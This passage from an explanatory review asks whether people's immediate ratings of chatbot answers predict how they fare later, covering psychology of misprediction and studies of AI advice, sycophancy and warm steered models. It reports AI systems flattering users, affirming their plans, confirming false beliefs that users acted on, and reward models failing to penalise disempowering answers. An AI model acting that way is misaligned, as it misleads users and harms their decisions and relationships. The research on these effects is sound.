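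The choosers had expected the larger chocolate to make others 2.20 points happier than the smaller one, but the size made no detectable difference. Overrating the chocolate may be only one reason that most people mispredicted the overall experience and chose the failure. The same choosers expected writing about a success to feel 2.71 points better than writing about a failure. If the two parts simply add up, their own predictions favoured the success by half a point, yet most of them chose the failure. When Hsee and Zhang asked 33 other people directly which option would make the participants happier, 66% wrongly named the failure with the larger chocolate.

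In *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes* (2021), Anvari, Olsen and colleagues repeated two of the experiments and reproduced the poem-book result. However, FORRT's *Distinction Bias*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the overall outcome as mixed.

Hsee and Zhang also found an exception when they replaced sales figures with a professor's grade for the book, from A to D. Comparing the grades made almost no difference to the answers. Students know how good a B is without seeing an A next to it. The bias should therefore be weaker for raters who know a subject well enough to judge an answer on its own.

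None of these experiments involved comparing written answers, so the application to AI feedback is an inference. A rater comparing a plan of twelve suggestions with one of eight might give weight to the four extra suggestions, even though a user who saw only one of the plans would not notice whether they were there. This does no harm if the longer plan is also better in other ways, but it could lead the rater to choose the worse plan if only the shorter one mentions that the pharmacist's new job includes two weeks of nights in every six.

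Comparison can also improve a judgement. Hsee and Zhang describe an earlier study of two candidates for a programming job, one with more experience in the relevant language and the other with better university grades. People who saw both were willing to pay more for the experienced programmer, while people who saw only one were willing to pay more if it was the candidate with better grades. Experience was hard to judge in isolation, so the comparison would probably help an employer who needs working code. Distinction bias is a mistake about how an option will feel to someone who has only that option, but the value of some answers depends on whether a program runs or a dose is correct. A difference between two such answers can be important even if the user would never notice it.

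As a remedy, Hsee and Zhang suggest predicting each experience as if it were the only one. A developer could do this by showing raters one answer at a time. But if different people scored the two answers, differences in their optimism would no longer cancel out when the scores are compared. Having the same person score both, some time apart, would avoid most of that problem.

### Expecting honesty to hurt

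People may also expect too little from candid answers. In *You can handle the truth*, Emma Levine and Taya Cohen (2018) randomly assigned people to be honest, kind or conscious of how they communicated, and had others only imagine doing so. The honesty group had to be completely honest with everybody in their lives for three days, according to Chicago Booth, the business school where Levine worked.

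*People can afford to be more honest than they think*, from the University of Chicago, describes a laboratory experiment in which participants honestly discussed personal and potentially difficult questions with someone close to them, and another in which participants gave someone close to them negative feedback. In all the paper's experiments, honesty was more pleasant and brought people closer to others than they had expected.

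Le (2025), in *Expressed and perceived honesty benefits relationships even when couples are not accurate*, says that people overestimate the harm of honesty and underestimate its benefit. Le and Chopik (2025), in *Harnessing the benefits of honesty*, add that overestimating how much the truth will hurt can make people less willing to tell it. In the formula, both mistakes give the candid answer a negative *d* without affecting the flattering one, so they can reverse a rater's choice.

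The people making these predictions were deciding whether to be honest with someone else, whereas a chatbot user receives the honest answer. The pharmacist has read the candid answer when she rates it, so she knows how much it hurts and only has to predict how she will feel about it later. A paid rater is more like Levine and Cohen's participants, because a rater who prefers the gentler answer may be guessing that a stranger could not handle the blunt one.

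Even paid raters are only roughly comparable to the participants, who underestimated, among other things, how much closer an honest conversation would bring them to someone. A blunt chatbot may not bring that benefit. The low scores that a reward model trained on hearts gave to some refusals aren't conclusive evidence of prediction errors either, since users can withhold a heart for other reasons.

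### Mistaking a smooth explanation for learning

A third possible error concerns answers that are easy to follow. If someone asks a chatbot for help with a physics problem, it could explain the full solution or ask them to attempt the first step. The full solution is more comfortable to read, and it may make them think they have learned more than they have.

Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, studied this effect in introductory physics courses at Harvard. They randomly divided 149 students into two groups for two consecutive classes. In the first class, one group listened to a polished lecture while the other worked on the same problems in small groups before the instructor explained the solution. The two groups swapped methods for the second class. Both methods used the same handouts and solutions.

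At the end of each class, the students said how much they felt they had learned and then took a 12-question multiple-choice test. After the active class, their feeling of learning was 0.56 standard deviations lower than after the lecture, but their test scores were 0.46 standard deviations higher. They also agreed more strongly after the lecture that they wanted all their physics classes taught that way.

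The formula gives a rough idea of how large the error was. If *b* is 1, the students' feelings were biased against the active class by 0.46 + 0.56 = 1.02 standard deviations. For any positive *b*, the bias must have been larger than 0.56. The calculation treats a standard deviation of feeling and a standard deviation of test score as equivalent only for convenience.

Deslauriers and colleagues think that students took the lecture's fluency as a sign of learning, and the effort of the active class as a sign that they were not learning. In interviews, 15 of 17 students said that the active classes felt disjointed compared with the lectures. The team measured fluency by agreement with "The instructor was effective at teaching", and students who agreed also felt that they had learned more. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a student who felt that a class had taught them a lot would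 probably agree with that statement anyway.

An earlier experiment that the team cites gives clearer evidence because it varied only the lecturer's delivery. Students watched a five-minute video of a lecturer who either spoke fluently or spoke unclearly and avoided eye contact. They expected to remember less from the poor speaker, but they remembered the same amount.

Not all teaching studies find the same pattern. *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* (Boedeker, Schlingmann and colleagues, 2024) used a very similar design with 146 medical students. The active class raised test scores by 0.27 standard deviations and the feeling of learning by 0.56. The students had worked in teams the year before and spent only a minute or two discussing each question, so they may have struggled less than the Harvard students.

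Ratings and learning also agreed in *Comparing active teaching to hybrid lecture-based method for learning radiology basics*, but this time both favored the lecture-based method. Students were more satisfied with it (9.4 out of 10, against 8.0 for active teaching), and their scores improved more.

*The Jigsaw teaching method compared to traditional teaching*, a randomised trial of a method in which students learn different parts of a topic and teach them to one another, included something closer to a forecast. In the traditional class, 87% of students believed it would improve their grades, compared with 42% in the jigsaw class. The two classes' test scores showed no large or statistically significant difference. If the test is a fair guide to grades, one group was much more optimistic than the other without good reason.

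These studies show that people can prefer the method that teaches them less, but not that they usually do. The preference seems to depend on how uncomfortable the better method is and how students interpret the discomfort. At the start of another physics course, Deslauriers and colleagues had an instructor give a 20-minute talk on why feelings of learning can mislead. By the end of the semester, over 65% of students said their view of active learning had improved. Students can also come to value active classes over a semester without such a talk, so it may not explain all of the improvement.

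Extending this result from lectures to chatbot text is again an inference. A lecture lasts over an hour and can't be reread, but someone who doubts they understood a written solution can go back and try it themselves. The Harvard experiment also tested learning only at the end of each class, so it does not show whether the method that felt worse left people better off months later.

### Teachers' ratings and later courses

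Universities collect students' ratings of teachers at the end of a course, and when a later course builds on an earlier one, they can also see how well the earlier teaching prepared students for it. These data are the closest parallel outside AI to comparing ratings given at the time of reading with later outcomes.

*Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) used records of 10,534 students at the United States Air Force Academy. The academy assigns students to professors at random, so good students cannot choose particular professors. Everyone taking introductory calculus follows the same syllabus and sits the same exam, and the professors divide the marking by question. Students must then take further courses that depend on calculus, even if they did badly in it.

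Professors with higher ratings tended to have students who did better in the calculus course (rank correlation 0.36) but worse in later courses (rank correlation −0.31). The professor whose students did worst in later courses had the sixth-best ratings. Carrell and West suggest that some professors teach closely to the exam, while others, often more experienced, give students a broader understanding that helps them later.

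Braga and colleagues found a similar pattern at Bocconi University, which had randomly assigned one year's intake of students to classes. They measured a teacher's effectiveness by students' grades in later courses. A teacher one standard deviation more effective than average had ratings about half a standard deviation lower, enough to move someone from the middle of the ranking to the 31st percentile. By contrast, teachers whose students did well in the teacher's own exam had better ratings, even though students gave the ratings before taking it.

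These effects were small for any one student. At the Air Force Academy, having a professor one standard deviation better at preparing students for later courses raised a student's later scores by 0.05 standard deviations. At Bocconi, the gap between the best and worst teacher of a course equaled about 3% of the average later grade and 1.4% of a graduate's starting pay. Ratings could therefore rank teachers in the wrong order for years without students noticing.

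Studies disagree on whether the relationship is negative. An earlier version of Carrell and West's paper, which covered more subjects, described ratings only as "poor predictors" of later achievement. *Evaluating Methods for Evaluating Instruction* (Weinberg, Fleisher and Hashimoto, 2007) found no relationship between ratings and later learning after controlling for students' current grades. A negative relationship would mean that choosing the highest-rated teachers harms later learning, while no relationship would mean that it makes no difference. *Do the Best Teachers Get the Best Ratings?* (Kornell and Hausman, 2016) reviewed such studies and concluded that universities should keep student ratings but not judge teaching by them alone.

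It is also unclear what error, if any, the students made. Weinberg and colleagues think the relationship is weak partly because students do not know how much they have learned, which would be an error of judgement. Braga and colleagues propose instead that students report how the course has been for them so far, including how hard they had to work. Effective teachers demand more effort, and weaker students find that effort harder. In support of this, ratings matched teachers' effectiveness better in classes with more able students.

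If that explanation is right, a low rating for a demanding teacher can be an accurate report of an unpleasant term. The student isn't predicting anything, so there is no forecast error, but a university that used the rating to predict later success would still be misled. The same could be true of a thumbs-down for a chatbot that makes its user work.

The result also depends on which later outcome the researchers choose. In *The Academic and Labor Market Returns of University Professors*, Braga and colleagues found that the teachers who most improved students' grades were only slightly more likely to be those who most improved their earnings. So a rating could be wrong as a prediction of later grades but right as a prediction of later pay. Neither grades nor pay measures how satisfied the students were with their lives, or even with their teacher, some years later.

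To find out whether raters of AI answers make prediction errors large enough to reverse their choices, a researcher could show people two answers to their own question and record how satisfied they expect to be with each. The researcher would then randomly assign each person one answer to follow and ask some weeks later how satisfied they were. If people expected flattering advice to leave them more satisfied than candid advice, but those who followed the candid advice were more satisfied on average, neither general optimism nor uniform exaggeration could explain the reversal.

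## Do people judge an AI answer differently after acting on it?

The most direct test is to have people rate an answer when they read it and again after they use it. Few researchers have done this with people's own requests. More often, researchers have measured something related, such as how people fared after taking a chatbot's advice, or how they rated conversations in which they also expressed regret.

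### Two ratings of the same answer

In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built BITE, a browser extension that runs in the background while people use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini and collects both ratings during everyday use. A language model checks whether each conversation fits one of nine topics, such as shopping, travel, job applications and homework. If it does, the user gets a pop-up to rate the answer on five-point scales for usefulness, clarity, relevance, accuracy, trustworthiness and harmfulness.

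The extension then waits for a sign that the user may have acted on the answer. It cannot see what people do away from the browser, so it relies on their email. When the user opens a message in Gmail, the language model sorts that by topic too, and the extension compares its words with those of earlier conversations on the same topic. The comparison uses the Jaccard similarity:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

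The similarity between two texts is the number of distinct words they share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. If an email has 60 distinct words, a conversation has 80, and they share 50, the similarity is 50 / 90, or 0.56. A similarity above 0.5 triggers a second pop-up, which shows the user the original question and answer and asks for new ratings.

A match does not prove that the user acted on the advice, as Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who asks about hotels in Lisbon may open a newsletter about them without booking anything, while a user who books by telephone may get no email to match. The threshold also excludes some of the best evidence, because an email with fewer than half as many different words as the conversation can never reach 0.5. A short booking confirmation will therefore not match a long discussion of an itinerary. The sorting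 by topic is also imperfect, and the model chose the right topic 77% of the time in a test on 200 sample conversations.

Eight people used BITE for two weeks. Five were students, and the others were a teaching assistant, an estate agent and an IT consultant. The extension recorded 182 conversations, 69% of them about homework. Participants gave both sets of ratings for 71 conversations, with the second set coming an average of 44 hours after the first.

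| Rating | Times it rose | Times it fell | Average change | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | −0.32 | above 0.1 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | −0.38 | 0.045 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | −0.28 | above 0.1 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | −0.75 | 0.068 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | +0.21 | 0.083 |

On average, people rated the answers worse on all five measures the second time. Only the fall in trust was statistically significant (*p* < 0.05), meaning that a difference at least this large would occur less than 5% of the time if nothing had really changed. The table omits usefulness, which is the closest of the six ratings to satisfaction.

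The 71 pairs of ratings came from only eight people, and one person who marks everything down can produce many falls, so the pairs cannot be treated as independent. If they were independent, 29 falls in clarity and no rises would be overwhelming evidence of a decline, and the reported *p*-values would be far too high. Gebreegziabher and colleagues used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, whose standard approximation gives exactly 0.068 when there are only four nonzero differences, all in the same direction. They probably ran the test on each participant's average, in which case the whole fall in clarity came from four people.

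The result for trust is also fragile, because five independent tests have a 23% chance of producing at least one *p*-value below 0.05 even when nothing has changed. A common correction for running five tests requires a *p*-value below 0.01, and the one for trust is not that low.

The study had no comparison group of people who rated an answer a second time without a matching email, and a larger sample would not fix that. People might be less generous the second time they rate anything, and those who began near the top of the five-point scale had more room to lower their rating than to raise it. Being asked may also change what people think. One participant said that the repeated questions had made her more aware of how readily the chatbot affirmed her, and that she had become more sceptical of its praise.

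The interviews help explain some of the changes. The estate agent had confidently emailed colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, and she lowered her rating because one of them told her the policy had been repealed. The teaching assistant discussed a school project with a chatbot, then read several papers and raised his ratings for relevance and accuracy. Another participant followed a chatbot's recipe, needed YouTube to make sense of it and ended up with less food than she expected, but BITE had not collected ratings for that conversation.

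Of the four explanations for the pharmacist's change of mind, missing information fits most of these cases. No participant described knowing all the relevant facts but misjudging how the result would feel. With so much homework in the sample, participants may have had few chances to make that mistake.

### Approval and regret in conversations with Claude

Much more data comes from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with *disempowerment potential*, meaning that they could lead users to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act in ways that did not fit their values. For example, a user might ask Claude to confirm that the neighbours are spying on them, to judge whether a partner is a bad person, or to write every message they send to someone they are courting.

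In the main analysis, language models classified 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 by severity. The most common kind of severe case, the potential to distort beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at roughly 8%.

The evidence on approval comes from a separate sample of over 500,000 interactions that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up to a larger share of the interactions with moderate or severe disempowerment potential than of the sample as a whole. This was true of all three kinds of disempowerment potential, and the pattern was similar across topics.

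Sharma and colleagues then looked at the smaller number of cases where the transcript contained signs that the potential had become real. Approval depended on what had gone wrong:

| What the transcript showed | Share of thumbs-up, compared with all rated interactions |
|---|---|
| Potential for any of the three harms | Higher |
| User had adopted a false belief | Higher |
| User had made a value judgement at odds with their own values | Much lower |
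| User had acted against their own values | Much lower |

In a typical case from the last row, a user sent a romantic interest a message Claude had written, then came back to say that it had not sounded like them and that they regretted sending it. Users who had adopted false beliefs had often acted too, for example by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators, but most still believed what Claude had confirmed. So acting on an answer does not guarantee a better-informed rating, because the user also has to see from the outcome that something was wrong.

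Part of this contrast comes from how the categories were defined. The classifier used expressions of regret as one sign that somebody had acted against their values, and people who express regret are unlikely to click thumbs-up. The comparison is also between different conversations, each rated only once, so it cannot show that anyone approved of an answer at first and later changed their mind.

The higher approval for potentially disempowering conversations may have other explanations. People who confide in a chatbot about a relationship may rate it generously whatever it says, and there is no record of how they would have rated a different answer. Many may also have been well served, since someone who wants a finished message and likes the one they get has not necessarily lost anything. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings could reflect a lasting human wish to defer to others.

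Regret is probably more common than it appears in these data. The researchers could examine only one conversation at a time, so they could detect regret only if the user expressed it in the conversation that caused it. If the pharmacist came to regret her new job, they would know only if she reopened a month-old chat to say so. She would be more likely to complain to a friend, and her thumbs-up would remain in the data. The researchers would also miss users who still hold a false belief, because those users have no reason to complain.

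In the sample of 1.5 million conversations, the classifier found users adopting false beliefs in 0.048% (about 720) and acting against their own values in 0.018% (about 270). It found no corresponding cases involving value judgements. Sharma and colleagues treat these figures as likely lower bounds. Any missed regret would be among the conversations that look successful, so the approval rate for those conversations is a poor guide to what users thought later.

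The team also tested whether a reward model favoured disempowering answers, as users appeared to. They wrote 360 prompts that invited such answers, had Claude produce 32 answers to each, and picked the ones that scored highest on a reward model for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Choosing from more answers did not change the share of disempowering ones much. The reward model did not favour these answers as clearly as the users' thumbs ratings would suggest, but it did not penalise them either.

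### Two or three weeks after personal advice

Researchers can learn how people fare after taking advice by assigning the advice at random and following up with everyone. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of this kind, which the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, ran with 2,302 people. Most participants spent 20 minutes talking to GPT-4o about a problem with their health, career or relationships. A control group talked to the same model about a hobby or interest for the same length of time. About 95% of participants answered a second survey two to three weeks later.

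Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice. In the control group, 59.5% said they had followed its suggestions about hobbies. People were not noticeably more cautious when the stakes were higher. Over 60% reported following advice that a language model had classed as high-stakes, for example because it would be hard to reverse.

The trial measured well-being before the conversation, right after it and at the follow-up, by combining ten questionnaires on topics such as mood, anxiety, sleep and social life. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than the control group on the combined scale (95% interval 0.03 to 0.15). By the follow-up, the difference had shrunk to 0.02, and the interval included zero.

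This initial dip is only relative to the control group, whose members chatted about a hobby. Luettgau and colleagues think those chats temporarily lifted people's well-being, which would make the other group look worse even if its members felt no worse than before. By the follow-up, well-being in both groups had roughly returned to its starting level.

The people who received the advice started slightly below the control group and ended level with it. Neither result fits the idea that the advice was soothing at first and harmful afterwards, which would have put them above the control group at the start and below it at the end. The results also don't fit the idea that an uncomfortable conversation helps later, because then they would have ended above the control group.

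The second survey also included the question, "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?" People who had discussed a problem gave much the same answers as the control group. In both groups, those who said they had followed the advice rated its effect about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who had not, and their well-being had also improved more. Following the advice may not have caused these differences, because people who are ready to change something in their lives may both follow advice and feel better for other reasons.

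Participants who said straight after the conversation that they intended to follow the advice were more likely to report later that they had done so. In an exploratory analysis, participants whose chatbot had flattered them more were also more likely to report following the advice, but the researchers had not varied the flattery, so they cannot say that it was the cause.

Some participants were randomly assigned a chatbot with access to their survey answers and personal details. They followed the advice slightly more often than participants whose chatbot had less information (77.7% against 73.6%). Their well-being at the follow-up was also a little higher than that of the other chatbot users, but no higher than the control group's.

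The trial is better evidence about well-being than about regret. Twenty minutes of advice is a small part of a month, and strong feelings about the advice might not show in people's answers about sleep and mood, just as McCain supporters' feelings about the election did not show in their answers about general happiness. A filter also blocked harmful-looking answers before anyone saw them. Because everyone talked to a chatbot, the trial cannot show whether either kind of conversation was better than none. The researchers collected ratings of the advice on the first day but asked a different question at the follow-up, so nobody's opinion of the same advice can be compared across the two dates.

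### High ratings without a matching effect

People can also rate an adviser highly even when it has little effect on what they do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would donate to the Against Malaria Foundation. The decision was binding if they won. Before deciding, some discussed it by text with ChatGPT, some discussed it with another participant, and some had no advice.

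Participants rated the AI adviser well above the human advisers on seven-point scales, with 5.82 versus 4.45 for rationality and 5.64 versus 4.35 for trustworthiness. They also found its advice more convincing and were slightly more likely to say that it had changed their minds. Yet the average donation was £25.80 with AI advice, £28.30 with human advice and £30.40 with none, and these differences were small enough to be due to chance.

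Perhaps the advice was too similar to produce different decisions. When advisers named a sum, the average was £36.70 from the AI and £35.90 from the humans. When asked to make the decision itself, the AI gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts, so it seems to have adapted its advice to the people it was talking to. It also affirmed the participant's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. Participants noticed that the AI agreed with them more, and those who saw more agreement in their adviser, human or AI, tended to see less manipulation.

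The experiment does not rule out a modest effect of AI advice on giving. Maier and colleagues compared AI advice with no advice and calculated that the data were only about 2.4 times as likely if the advice made no difference as if it did. There is also no correct amount to donate, so advice that left donations unchanged was not necessarily bad. Participants rated their advisers once, before they could know the lottery result, and nobody asked them later whether they were glad of their choice.

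Education has a clearer standard, because an exam can show whether somebody has learned anything. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. In each of four sessions, a teacher reviewed a maths topic, the pupils worked through practice problems, and then they took an exam on similar problems without any help. During practice, some classes had only their books and notes, some had an ordinary chatbot using GPT-4, and some had a version that was given teachers' solutions and instructed to give hints instead of answers.

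| Help during practice | Practice score, compared with books only | Exam score, compared with books only | What pupils believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower | That they had done no worse and learned no less |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% higher | No clear difference | That they had done significantly better on the exam |

Pupils with either chatbot therefore overestimated what it had done for them. Bastani and colleagues think many pupils used the ordinary chatbot as a crutch. The most common message pupils sent it was "What is the answer?", and its answers were right only about half the time.

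This resembles the Harvard physics classes, where students felt that they had learned more from the lecture that taught them less. The pupils answered the survey at the end of the session, after struggling through an exam without the chatbot, and that experience did not correct their view. They presumably had no marks yet, and each had practised in only one way, so they had nothing to compare their performance with. If a developer had asked them to rate the ordinary chatbot at that point, their ratings would have come after the outcome and still not reflected the harm.

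The experiment has limits as evidence about chatbots generally. *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026) notes that the study covered one subject at one school, when chatbots were still a novelty, and measured only short-term learning. The pupils' beliefs about their learning are also not the same as satisfaction, since some may have wanted to finish the problems quickly, and the ordinary chatbot worked for that purpose.

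### Which studies measured a changed judgement?

BITE is the only one of these five studies that asked people the same question about an answer before and after the outcome. A study has to do this to show that people change their minds about the answer.

| Study | Earlier measure | Later measure | Changed judgement of the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gebreegziabher and colleagues | Ratings of an answer | The same ratings, about 44 hours later | Yes, but not necessarily after acting on it |
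| Sharma and colleagues | None | One thumbs rating, alongside any signs of regret or false belief | No |
| Luettgau and colleagues | Ratings of the advice; well-being | Whether people followed the advice and felt better for it; well-being | No, only changes in well-being |
| Maier and colleagues | Planned donation | Final donation; ratings of the adviser | No, only changes in the planned donation |
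| Bastani and colleagues | Practice score | Exam score; belief about learning | No, only an outcome and a belief about it |

Ratings in *RLHS* also fell once shoppers learned how their purchases had turned out, but the researchers supplied those outcomes. BITE is the only one of these studies that found people revising their opinion of answers to their own requests. Its evidence is 71 pairs of ratings from eight people over two weeks, which is too short a time to reveal much about the effects of repeated use. The other four studies give reasons to expect that early ratings and later outcomes will sometimes diverge, but they don't show how often people would notice and rate the answer differently.

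## Does liking an AI at first predict how people fare after weeks of use?

People tend to use chatbots repeatedly, so the effects can extend beyond a single answer. Someone may like a chatbot's manner on the first day but find it annoying by the twentieth, and regularly confiding in a chatbot may affect other parts of their life. Several trials much larger than the BITE study have followed people through repeated conversations.

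### Liking and wanting

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) draws on a distinction that psychologists use to explain addiction. *Liking* is the pleasure an experience gives, and *wanting* is the desire to seek it out or continue it. They usually go together, but a person can want something more while enjoying it less. For example, someone may reach for their phone dozens of times a day and get little pleasure from it.

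Liking is a form of experienced utility. Wanting is closer to decision utility, because it affects what people choose. The two can differ even when people correctly predict their experience, since a person can know that another hour of scrolling will be dull and still want it.

### A month with a warm or a cold model

Kirk and colleagues wanted models that differed in warmth and in little else. When a language model processes text, each of its layers represents the words as long lists of numbers called activations. The team took pairs of replies, one that sought a relationship with the user and one that avoided it, and used them to train a *steering vector*. This is a list of numbers that makes the first kind of reply more likely when added to the activations:

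$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

Here *h* stands for the activations at one layer, *v* for the steering vector, and *λ* for the dose. At a dose of +1 the model, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, was humorous, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and showed a personal interest in the user. At −1 it was formal and impersonal, and at 0 it behaved as usual. Written instructions could have produced similar differences, but users can persuade a model to abandon its instructions. When the team simulated users asking for a different manner, scores on a 10-point scale of relationship-seeking changed by about 4 points for instructed models and by less than 0.25 for steered models.

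In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The team randomly assigned each person one of five doses from −1 to +1, a subject (their own emotional life or UK policy), and a model with or without memory of earlier conversations. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had a single session and answered questions again roughly a month later.

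After every conversation in the main trial, participants rated the model from 0 to 100 for how engaging, likeable and helpful it was. They rated the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Ratings fell by 0.17 points per session for the warm models and rose by 0.19 for the cold ones, so each accounted for about half of the change. Participants had therefore underrated the cold models at first as well as overrating the warm ones.

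By contrast, people rated the warm models only 0.22 points more helpful than the cold ones over the month (95% interval −1.85 to 2.29), and this difference did not change significantly over time. Helpfulness ratings would have given a developer no clear basis for choosing between them on either the first day or the last.

Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences overestimate people's long-term approval of relationship-seeking behaviour. Their results support this much more for appeal than for usefulness. The warm models were still slightly more engaging after 20 sessions, but their advantage was 4 points, down from 11 in the first session. The first-session results would not mislead a developer who cared only about engagement, but they could mislead one who had to weigh warmth against a drawback, because an 11-point advantage might outweigh the drawback when a 4-point advantage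 would not.

People rated the conversation they had just finished and did not predict how much they would enjoy later ones, so a high score on the first day could be accurate even if the pleasure later wore off. Their situation would then be like the pharmacist's if her tastes changed during the month.

People found a warmth dose of 0.5 the most appealing, and the full dose put some of them off. The team estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was about as warm as Llama at a dose of 0.28.

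### Attachment without better health

While the appeal of the warm models faded, some signs of wanting grew. Participants rated how sad they were that each week's conversations were over. Their sadness increased by an average of 1.9 points a week, and faster with warmer models. Over the month, it was 6 points higher among users of warm models than among users of cold ones. Yet all groups felt less connected to the AI and less understood by it over time. At the end, people who had talked to a warm model rated themselves 5.8 points more likely to seek AI companionship in the future. A single session with a warm model had no clear effect of this kind a month later.

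The growing sadness may not reflect attachment, because most of the increase came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the model, and people can be sad at the end of anything they have done daily for a month. Participants could also stay without extra pay to say goodbye, and 44% did. The odds of staying were twice as high as after a single session, but the team had not randomly assigned people to the two trials. On average, participants were not significantly more likely to say goodbye to warm models than to cold ones.

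Kirk and colleagues also looked at how each person's liking and wanting changed. Both increased for 45% of participants, but 23% came to want the AI more while liking it less, which the team regards as a possible sign of dependency. They estimate that one extra person shows this pattern for every 23 who use a warm model instead of a cold one. They classified people only by the direction of each trend, so they grouped someone whose liking fell slightly with someone who had grown to dislike the model.

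The team measured depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connectedness and general well-being before and after the month, and combined them into two scores.

| Score at the end of the month | Warm minus cold, in standard deviations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional health | 0.00 | −0.05 to 0.05 |
| Social health | 0.04 | −0.02 to 0.10 |

The intervals are narrow enough to rule out all but very small effects, at least for a few minutes of conversation a day. The warm models' extra appeal therefore predicted no noticeable benefit or harm.

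Conversation topic was the only factor in the trial for which people ended up slightly worse off with the option they liked more at first. In the first session, people found conversations about their emotional lives 3.9 points more likeable than conversations about policy. After a month, their emotional health was 0.06 standard deviations lower than that of people who had discussed policy. Kirk and colleagues suspect that the emotional conversations failed to help more than that they did harm, because people who had them for a month did about as well as those who had a single session, while people who discussed policy did better. This comparison with single-session participants was also made between the two trials and was not randomised. Participants rated the emotional conversations 4.3 points less helpful on average, which was some sign of the worse outcome.

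### Three weeks with an AI that agrees

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested three versions of GPT-4o that differed in how much they agreed with people. The sycophantic version affirmed the user's views, the neutral one offered several perspectives without taking sides, and the challenging one questioned the user's reasoning. They ran the neutral version's responses through the model a second time to remove any remaining words of validation.

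Their longest study randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to one of these versions or to no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters. The researchers picked topics where the user had done or was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone, so that uncritical agreement could do harm.

People who talked to the sycophantic AI were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people who talked to the neutral one (5.51 vs. 5.70 on a 7-point scale). The difference was small (*d* = 0.20, a fifth of a standard deviation), and the team had planned the measure as exploratory, so the result needs to be replicated. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people.

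Ibrahim and colleagues think that the sycophantic AI led people to judge their friends and families by a higher standard. People felt better understood by the humans in their lives than by the AI, by 0.56 points with the neutral AI but only 0.13 points with the sycophantic one. This narrower gap statistically accounted for 41% of the difference in satisfaction. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, the team tested another explanation, that sycophantic AI makes users blame the other person in a conflict, and found no such effect after one conversation.

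The 0.19-point difference is between two kinds of AI, so it does not show that either group became less satisfied than they would have been without AI.

Participants' ratings of the AI would not have revealed the harm to their friendships. They rated the sycophantic AI as more helpful than the other versions, felt better after talking to it, and were readier to act on its advice. Most of these ratings stayed level or fell slightly over the three weeks, and people felt increasingly understood. A developer who asked for a satisfaction rating after all 12 conversations would still have preferred the sycophantic version. Asking later or more often does not help detect this kind of harm if the questions are only about the chatbot.

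These results conflict with those of Kirk and colleagues, whose participants felt less understood over time and found warm models no more helpful than cold ones. The trials used different models and topics, so there is no way to tell which difference was responsible. The appeal of friendliness may fade sooner than the pleasure of being told one is right. However, steering Llama towards warmth also made it more sycophantic, raising its average score on sycophancy tests from 37% at a dose of −1.5 to 89% at +1.5. It would therefore be unsafe to conclude from the Kirk trials that sycophancy doesn't affect helpfulness ratings.

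Ibrahim and colleagues also had 500 other people chat briefly with each version, unlabelled, and choose one to continue with. The sycophantic version was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. None of these 500 people were in the three-week study, so there is no way to compare anyone's initial choice with their later satisfaction.

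In another of the team's experiments, people had one conversation with either the sycophantic AI or the neutral one. Those who used the sycophantic AI expected that it would take more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand their situation (*d* = 0.18). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about it enough. The researchers did not check whether the later conversations took more effort. If people overestimate the effort, as Levine and Cohen's participants underestimated how pleasant honesty would be, they may avoid conversations they would have been glad to have.

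### Five days with a personalised AI

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) asked participants directly about regret. They analysed data from 992 people who had talked to an AI about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's AI started afresh each day, a second group's had summaries of the earlier conversations, and a third group's had a profile based on a long questionnaire.

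After the final conversation, participants rated how much they agreed that sharing personal information with the AI had been the right decision, that they regretted it, and that they would do it again. Regret was slightly higher with the questionnaire profile (*d* = 0.13) and with the memory (*d* = 0.08) than with neither. Both differences could be due to chance, although one of the paper's figure captions suggests that the profile may increase regret.

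This measure is only distantly related to regret about an answer. The questions were about having confided in the AI, and someone could be content with that but still wish they had ignored its advice. The team also asked these questions right after the last session, before participants had much chance to see the effects of the advice or the disclosures.

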